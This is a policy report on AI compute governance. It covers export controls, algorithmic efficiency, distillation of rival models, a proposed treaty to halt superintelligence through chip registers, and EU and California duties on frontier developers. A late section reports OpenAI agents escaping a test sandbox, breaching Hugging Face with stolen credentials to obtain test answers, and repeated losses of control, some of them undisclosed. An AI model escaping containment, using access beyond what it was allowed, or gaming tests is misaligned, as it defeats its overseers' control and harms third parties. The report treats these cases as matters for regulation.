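| Llama 2 | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 2,000 |
| Average of three families | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | about 80 |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it, and their full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of two to six times a year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. After two years, officials who want to watch everyone able to train such a model would still be looking for clusters of 2,000 chips at the fourfold rate, but for just ten ordinary servers at the twentyfold rate.

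Some of the gains come after the main stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and rewards it for good answers. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. DeepSeek took the same step from V3 to R1 a few months after OpenAI, without training a new base model. This kind of progress suits a company with few chips, at least until its rivals start spending heavily on reinforcement learning too.

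Chatham House uses DeepSeek as its main example of developers adapting to a lack of hardware. It credits better memory management and synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. Synthetic data only partly gets around that limit, because generating it takes chips unless a developer gets it from someone else's model.

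### Learning from other companies' models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a standard technique. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size, which took far more compute, the model solved 47 per cent.

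Using a competitor's model this way usually breaks the terms of service. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, though text it collected from the web could have contained some. Anthropic gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

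Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used more than five times that many examples to train its small models, so the exchanges can't explain much of its success unless Anthropic missed many more. Even all 16 million would be a small addition to a large model's training data. If they averaged 2,000 word fragments each, they would total 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the text that V3 learned from. A developer who distils still needs a good base model and the chips to train it.

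A company that relies on distillation can follow the leading developer closely but will find it hard to overtake. DeepSeek's R1 paper says that going further may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which take compute.

American developers have responded by closing accounts, checking customers' identities and looking for patterns of questions that suggest copying. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, which gives a copier less to learn from. Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, wherever they operate. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the current pressures on Chinese developers. These measures cost the government very little, because the company whose model is being copied has its own reasons to stop the copying. But the company has to distinguish copiers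 from legitimate customers who ask many questions, and a copier with thousands of accounts can make each one look ordinary.

### Why compute still matters if algorithms drive progress

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single training run. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

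The first claim is about how much compute goes into one finished model, and the second is about everything a company has to do to learn how to make it. Researchers try many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial needs chips. They also use chips to generate training data and run reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues' sixfold saving counts only the compute for training the model itself, so it excludes all of this.

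A single large run can take up a small share of a developer's compute spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. Serving customers accounts for much of the rest, but the company could clearly afford many experiments for each model it releases.

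Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour can come from people or AI. A company with the same labour as a rival but a tenth of its research compute would progress at 35 per cent of the rival's speed. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times the labour. The exponents are rough, but Lin described the same problem in Beijing when he complained that his team had ideas to test and too few spare chips to test them on.

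Kaplan's first statement weakens the case for chip controls. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had compute equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,500 H100s. Chinese developers who knew Anthropic's methods could therefore train many models with that much compute, and no realistic tightening of the controls would stop them. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, similarly argued that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

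The Claude figures should be read with caution because "most" models may not include the strongest ones. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news really bad for proposals that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that reproducing the first Fable 5 with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

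The second statement supports controls that limit a country's total stock of chips. If compute mainly affects how quickly a country's researchers make discoveries, that total matters more than whether one company can assemble a large cluster. Selling China a million H200s would speed up its research even if nobody ever used more than a few thousand for one training run. A smuggled shipment of a few hundred makes little difference, so officials with limited time should give priority to large licences and large diversions.

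Compute also loses some of its value if the discoveries made with it leak. A Chinese company that reads about a new method, or hires someone who knows it, can skip the failed experiments that its American rival had to run. Export controls and secrecy therefore reinforce each other, and the American government would waste part of its effort if it put a lot of work into export controls while American companies neglected secrecy.

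### Who gains most from better algorithms

Sastry and colleagues reply that the developers with the most chips turn efficiency gains into still more capable models. Figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough check of this claim. On their scale, the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, while algorithmic progress alone, with training compute held constant, would have raised it by about 0.3. A developer who adopted every new method immediately but got no more chips would therefore fall behind by about 0.25 units a year, or about five and a half months of progress at the frontier.

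Some algorithms also work better at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, where a design change saves 10 per cent in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A company without big clusters would gain less from such a method and might not discover it, because the benefit would look small in its experiments.

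The reply holds for the race for first place, but a country with fewer chips can still reach any given level of capability later. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's training compute and can use the same methods. If the compute needed to reach the same level falls sixfold each year, the developer could match the rival's present model in about 15 months without acquiring more chips. That delay could be very useful to a government that wants time to protect its hospitals and banks before a certain hacking ability spreads, but the controls would have failed if the goal was to keep the ability out of China for good.

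### The China without controls that nobody can observe

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. The controls arrived just as AI spending took off in the United States. Chinese companies also had less money than their American rivals, which would have limited their chip purchases even without the controls. And the controls were never complete, since Nvidia legally sold weaker chips while smugglers and overseas data centres supplied stronger ones. The observed gap of seven to nine months reflects all of these factors.

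The controls also changed what Chinese companies chose to do. DeepSeek might have put less effort into saving compute if it could have bought all the H100s it wanted, and Huawei would have had more trouble finding customers for its first AI chips. Critics can point to both as drawbacks of the policy. But DeepSeek's engineers might have been just as careful with compute if they'd had ten times the chips, and produced a better model. The Chinese government had also been trying to build a domestic chip industry for years before October 2022.

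European developers could buy Nvidia's chips freely throughout this period and still have not caught up with the American leaders, so access to chips is not enough by itself. However, they had less money and fewer researchers than China's largest companies, which makes them a poor guide to how Chinese developers would have done without chip controls.

Better evidence would come from inside the companies, such as how many chips they tried to order, which experiments they cancelled and how long customers waited for access. DeepSeek's V5 should also provide some evidence. If DeepSeek trains it on Ascend chips and the model is competitive, at least one leading developer will have a real domestic substitute for Nvidia chips. A delay or a return to Nvidia would suggest that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory still limit domestic production.

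## A proposed international agreement built on counting chips

The United States controls chip exports to keep China behind, but governments could also use chips to hold everyone back, including their own companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that sees advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), if anyone builds it with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many experts put the chance of extinction nearer 10 per cent, but argue that even this would justify a halt, perhaps for decades.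 They accept that no government is ready to agree to a halt.

### The terms

A council would govern the agreement. At first it would consist of only the United States and China, and both would have to consent to any decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose new limits. The main obligations build on one another:

1. Members ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. They also ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already published the weights of many of these and nobody can recall them.
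2. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
3. Within 120 days, members find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and register its chips. They update the register at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.
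4. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. A plant that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Members can normally buy chips from each other, while non-members normally cannot buy any.
5. Inspectors check what the registered chips are doing, with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs. If they cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off. The council can also order an inspection of a suspected secret site, which the host country must open within 24 hours.
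6. Members restrict research that would make powerful general-purpose AI easier to train or the agreement harder to verify.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Members can use sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes against anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

The ban starts at a low threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek used about four times as much compute for R1. In its explanation of the thresholds, MIRI says it would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late. Because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, MIRI chose a low figure, which it admits is still a gamble. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers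 safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore train a small model but would need years to train a banned one.

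### Finding the clusters

Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly authorities could find clusters of different sizes.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
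| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the target dates would let authorities find each cluster shortly before it could finish a banned run, but an owner of 100 chips who started training three weeks before the agreement took effect would finish before the target date. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's text, which gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. MIRI concedes that officials probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

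Satellites and electricity records work well for finding sites with 10,000 chips or more. To find a cluster of 100, officials would depend on sales records, mandatory reports, interviews and informers. Most of these need the host government's help, so they are weakest when that government is cheating. Smuggled chips are even harder to find because they may have no sales records. Chinese police could probably find many of those already in China, but American inspectors would have to trust that they had tried.

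Another weakness is that the council must unanimously approve each inspection of a suspected secret site, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by forbidding members to obstruct each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, and by promising asylum to people who report violations. A veto would also look suspicious, but the other side could not tell whether it was meant to hide a violation or to protect a legitimate military secret at the site.

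### Why the plan has to restrict research

Limits on chips and training runs would lose their effect if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. At that rate, the council would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to keep blocking the same models. It would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to about five after the first year and fewer than two after the second. That limit would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years, or in about a year and a half at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate. Inspectors would eventually need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

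A low starting threshold delays this problem. If a dangerous model would need 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, the requirement would take about four years to fall to 10^24 at the threefold rate, or two and a half at the sixfold rate, and the ban would not need to change until then. If the true requirement is already close to 10^24, there is no delay. A reader of MIRI's explanation raised a worse possibility, that 10^20 FLOP might be enough. A single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, so a chip register would not help.

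Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold rate. A steady decline in required compute would give the council time to adjust, but a sudden drop might leave its thresholds too high. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that spreading training over many sites would also weaken detection, although they expect controls on compute to stay relevant.

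The chip limits alone would slow research somewhat, since developers could no longer run large experiments. But anyone could still test ideas in runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission, and share what worked. The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods, on more efficient AI chips and on new ways to make them. It divides this work into controlled research, which members must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. Members may not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research in any country. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, stays legal.

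A government could use research as a lever without going nearly so far. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommend studying ways to steer leading researchers towards safer work and to protect algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. They think developers probably neglect the security of these secrets even more than that of model weights. Better secrecy would slow the spread of new methods without banning anyone from looking for them. That could preserve a lead over a rival, but it would not achieve a halt, because the company that discovered a method could still use it.

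### Fifteen ways to lose the option

A government that does not want a halt today might still want to be able to impose one later. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett takes the Scher agreement as the model for such a halt and identifies fifteen developments that would make it impractical. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Examples | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
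|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose control of hardware | Chips spread too widely to trace; owners defeat the monitoring | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Training thresholds stop working | Algorithms keep improving; limits on research fail | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous models already exist | A developer trains one; someone releases its weights | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint becomes politically difficult | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections | 0 | 2 | 3 |

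Some failures would lead to others. If limits on research failed, for example, algorithms would keep improving and a dangerous model would need less and less compute. Untracked chips would make this worse, because more people could use the improved algorithms on hardware that inspectors weren't monitoring.

Barnett reached these ratings by reasoning rather than measurement. They don't show how likely each failure is, and another analyst might rate some failures differently. Still, it is plausible that all five failures Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse concern algorithms or models. Governments can buy back or seize chips, though Barnett thinks very wide proliferation might be irreversible in practice. But they cannot make people forget a method or verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. A government could therefore keep a perfect chip register and still lose the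 ability to restrain AI.

The task would change most if someone created a dangerous model. The Scher agreement lets people keep running existing models, which is much easier to supervise than a system that checks what each model is used for. That permission rested on a judgement in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. It looks less safe now that American companies use their models to speed up work on the next ones. If a model can do the research, inspectors will miss much of it by interviewing human researchers, and they will have to watch inference as well as training.

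Nobody knows in advance where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to act early. On its own, this argument could justify almost any restriction at any time, but Barnett limits it by recommending measures that impose relatively little burden now: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, learning what developers' models can do, and talking to China. Small buyers could rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in fewer places.

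### Intrusion and concentrated power

The agreement would put inspectors from a rival power inside commercial data centres, where they could see code, trade secrets and perhaps medical records. Even a small organisation, such as a university department with three servers of eight H100s each, would have to register its servers and might have to move them. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could not take data away and that people already accept close inspection of dangerous sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and American regulators station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. These examples show that continuous inspection is possible, but AI inspectors would sometimes need to look through customers' files, which nuclear inspectors do not. Checks built into chips might eventually replace some of this access.

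The arrangement would also give the United States and China great power over everyone else's computing. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Any member could use force against a suspected violator, and the council would review the action afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, but a smaller country could not.

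Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency to prevent abuse. This answer is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon, because anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible would be accepting a new surveillance system to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

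### Countries that refuse

In a separate reply to critics, MIRI argues that a halt could last even if some countries stayed out. Members would control nearly all production of advanced chips, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out. Members could also use the coalition's computing power, while other countries would face trade restrictions. Researchers who moved abroad to escape the rules would still risk arrest for assisting banned work. MIRI concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel its advantage in compute, but expects this to take a country with few chips many years. That is a guess, though a reasonable one, because such a country would have to make most of the discoveries itself.

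The reply works for a small country but not for the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Both governments would have to join, and the agreement conflicts with their present policies. The United States uses chips to stay ahead, while the agreement would give up its lead and let China buy chips under supervision. China has spent years trying to stop depending on foreign suppliers and would have to open its new factories to inspectors.

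Diplomacy has started at a much lower level. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi later agreed in Shenzhen that humans should make major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Before the September agreements, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had advised against expecting the two leaders to slow AI, but did not rule it out.

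These steps resemble the joint declarations and exchanges of information that begin a gradual route sketched by Scher and colleagues, and they involve no limits on training runs or counting of chips.

### Policing research

The restrictions on research may be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Scher and colleagues hope that the small number of researchers involved will make this easier. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people, track their employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as Western governments did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. Most scientists want a legal job and a good reputation, so a ban would probably stop most research done openly.

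It would be much less effective against a small secret group. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without attracting attention. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical training, so a breakthrough might come from someone officials hadn't thought to interview. It is also hard to separate restricted research from other research. A better way to train a model of proteins may work equally well for a language model, and its inventor may not know this at the start.

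American law offers an uncertain precedent. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In 1979 officials tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. Nuclear secrecy also had a safeguard, because anyone who learned the design still needed scarce materials to build a bomb. AI research has a similar safeguard only while using a new method takes many chips.

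### What a chip register can support

Controls on chips and research would therefore depend on each other. Research limits would keep the compute requirement high enough for a chip register to matter. Inspectors would use the register to find where to compare training code with the approved list, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. Officials would lose much of this evidence if they lost track of the chips, so adding research limits would make a halt more durable but would not provide an independent backup to chip controls.

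Whether a government needs research limits depends on its goal. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some research limits. A government that only wants to know who is training the largest models, or to delay a rival, does not need them.

The work needed to build the register also depends on the smallest cluster it must include. Most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, which officials could register in days. Registering these would help enforce export controls and supervise developers even if nobody agreed to a halt. Finding the many clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips would take much more work and cover only a small share of the world's compute. That effort is worthwhile mainly to a government that fears what a single hidden cluster could produce.

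## Duties on AI developers in the European Union and the United States

A government can regulate the developers in its own market without foreign consent, whereas a treaty to count chips needs the agreement of rival powers. The European Union and California already have laws that specify what developers of powerful models must test, publish and report, wherever they got their chips. Export controls don't restrict OpenAI or Anthropic, which can legally rent as many American chips as they can afford.

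### The largest models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. If a company builds a recruitment program on another company's language model, the program can still be a high-risk system, and each company then has its own duties.

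The strictest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a scale that affects the whole EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses this risk, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this the most concrete threshold now in force. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 is well below it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model if it thinks the model is dangerous enough.

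A developer has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has reached the threshold. Under Article 55 of the Act, it must also:

- test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce any systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and make a company restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The largest fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, about six times what BIS fined Applied Materials. The power to impose such fines began only on 2 August 2026, so by December an investigation had had little time to reach that stage.

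The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That is less than half of the 299 positions in BIS's Export Enforcement, and some of the office's units fund research or encourage companies to adopt AI. But the office has far fewer companies to supervise for systemic risk than BIS has exporters.

The EU has already delayed another part of the Act. Most duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

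The EU AI Act's separate duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but legislators could relax them too. That would be harder than suspending an American export control. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree to amend the Act, whereas BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule by publishing a notice.

### What California asks of frontier developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

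| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Main duties | Test the model; assess and reduce risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |
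| Enforcer | AI Office | State attorney general |

A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), this covers a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in particular ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and the company must review the framework every year.

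SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. A company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it to customers, and a duty that began at release would not cover that period.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know more about their models than officials do, so the state lets them choose their safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which officials can check. Officials can also use what they learn to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of incident reports, according to ZwillGen, so the public will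 see some of the evidence.

An early dispute showed a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that these safeguards were needed only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

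If the law mainly holds a company to its own promises, the company has good reason to keep them vague. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The European duty to reduce risks avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a company has promised. But officials then have to decide how much reduction is enough, and they may know less about the model than the company does.

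California's penalty is also small for the largest developers. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. Several violations could bring the total into the millions, but that would still be less than the cost of delaying a major product by a day.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face thought they were trying to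 get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was obeying California law. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

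OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

Bonta sued under older laws. Press accounts describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and none mentions a claim under SB 53. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident may explain this. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have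 lost control of agents dozens of times without having to report most of the incidents to the state.

The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state is suing two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The state is also asking the court to take any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which could cost the company far more.

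California sued 47 days after the subpoena, whereas the Commerce Department's BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it. The comparison overstates California's speed, because OpenAI had announced the attack itself and a lawsuit is only the start of a case. Still, a regulator can simply question a company whose identity and address it knows. The attorney general's office was still building its technical staff. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, reported in November 2025 that it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

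No chip control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI, an American company, was allowed to use its chips. A regulator with staff inside the company might have noticed the earlier escapes and insisted on better isolation.

### The tests applied to chips

Frontier developers are even more concentrated than many parts of the chip supply chain. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted roughly five frontier laboratories when it commented on a proposal for federal testing. Officials can easily find these laboratories but cannot easily see what happens inside them. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the times it lost control of its agents. BIS had a similar problem with Megaspeed's processors.

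A government can also exclude a developer from its market. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, even if it trained the model in China, so they cover some foreign companies that do not depend on American suppliers. But exclusion matters much less to a company that does not need European customers. A Chinese developer that trained a model on smuggled chips and sold it only in China would have no duties to the AI Office or California. The EU would also have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no European assets.

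These duties also do little to constrain criminals. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights, but someone who steals the weights will not comply with the law's requirement to write a safety framework.

Compliance with these duties is hard to measure, even though their thresholds are numbers. Officials can check whether a report arrived within 15 days much more easily than whether a company tested its model thoroughly. Two teams could spend the same number of hours testing whether a model can help with biological weapons and reach opposite conclusions because one knew better questions to ask.

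The compute thresholds tie both laws to chips. About 3,250 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed for three months would reach the European threshold, and reaching California's would take ten times as many. If a developer claimed that its chips had run at only 20 per cent, its declared total would halve. Regulators could judge whether the claim was plausible if they had a register of the developer's chips and records of how it used them.

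Better algorithms therefore weaken these laws as well as chip controls. Anthropic, for instance, said it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A company covered by SB 53 because of one large model still has to keep its framework, but it has to publish reports only for models above the threshold. Legislators can fix this without replacing the duties, which would work equally well with a different trigger.

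### Limits on access to running models

A developer can also get more from a model without extra training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, this cuts the training compute needed for an ability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model would be far below both thresholds, even though its developer was using a lot of compute for inference, because the thresholds count only the compute used to make a model.

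Governments could set limits on inference like those Chatham House proposed. As long as a model's weights stay private, every request goes through the developer or a cloud company, which can check the customer's identity, limit the number of requests, refuse dangerous ones and keep records. The Trump administration used this lever when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models.

Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, so these controls are closer to ready than most of the hardware mechanisms. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but a second person rated seven of the twenty, agreed on five and differed slightly on the other two.

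That readiness assumes an honest company and a user of low or medium skill. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Checks outside the model, such as a cloud company's identity checks, can still work after retraining, but only if the person needs the company's servers, and a small model can run on a home computer.

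Identity checks are also harder to apply to inference than to training. A customer training a large model rents thousands of chips for months, which a cloud company will notice, whereas a customer using a finished model may send a few short requests, often from a program, as millions of others do. The accounts that Anthropic said were used to distil Claude averaged about 670 exchanges each. To find such copying, a company has to compare accounts and sometimes read what people ask, which intrudes on privacy much more than recording who rented a data centre.

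These limits would be most useful against users of a few powerful private models whose developers are willing to cooperate. A government could start with these models without recruiting many inspectors, because the companies would do the daily checking. It would still need auditors who could tell whether the companies were checking properly.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law comparable to SB 53, but the executive branch has started to act without one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop these demands as easily as Trump revoked the 2023 order on reporting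 large training runs.

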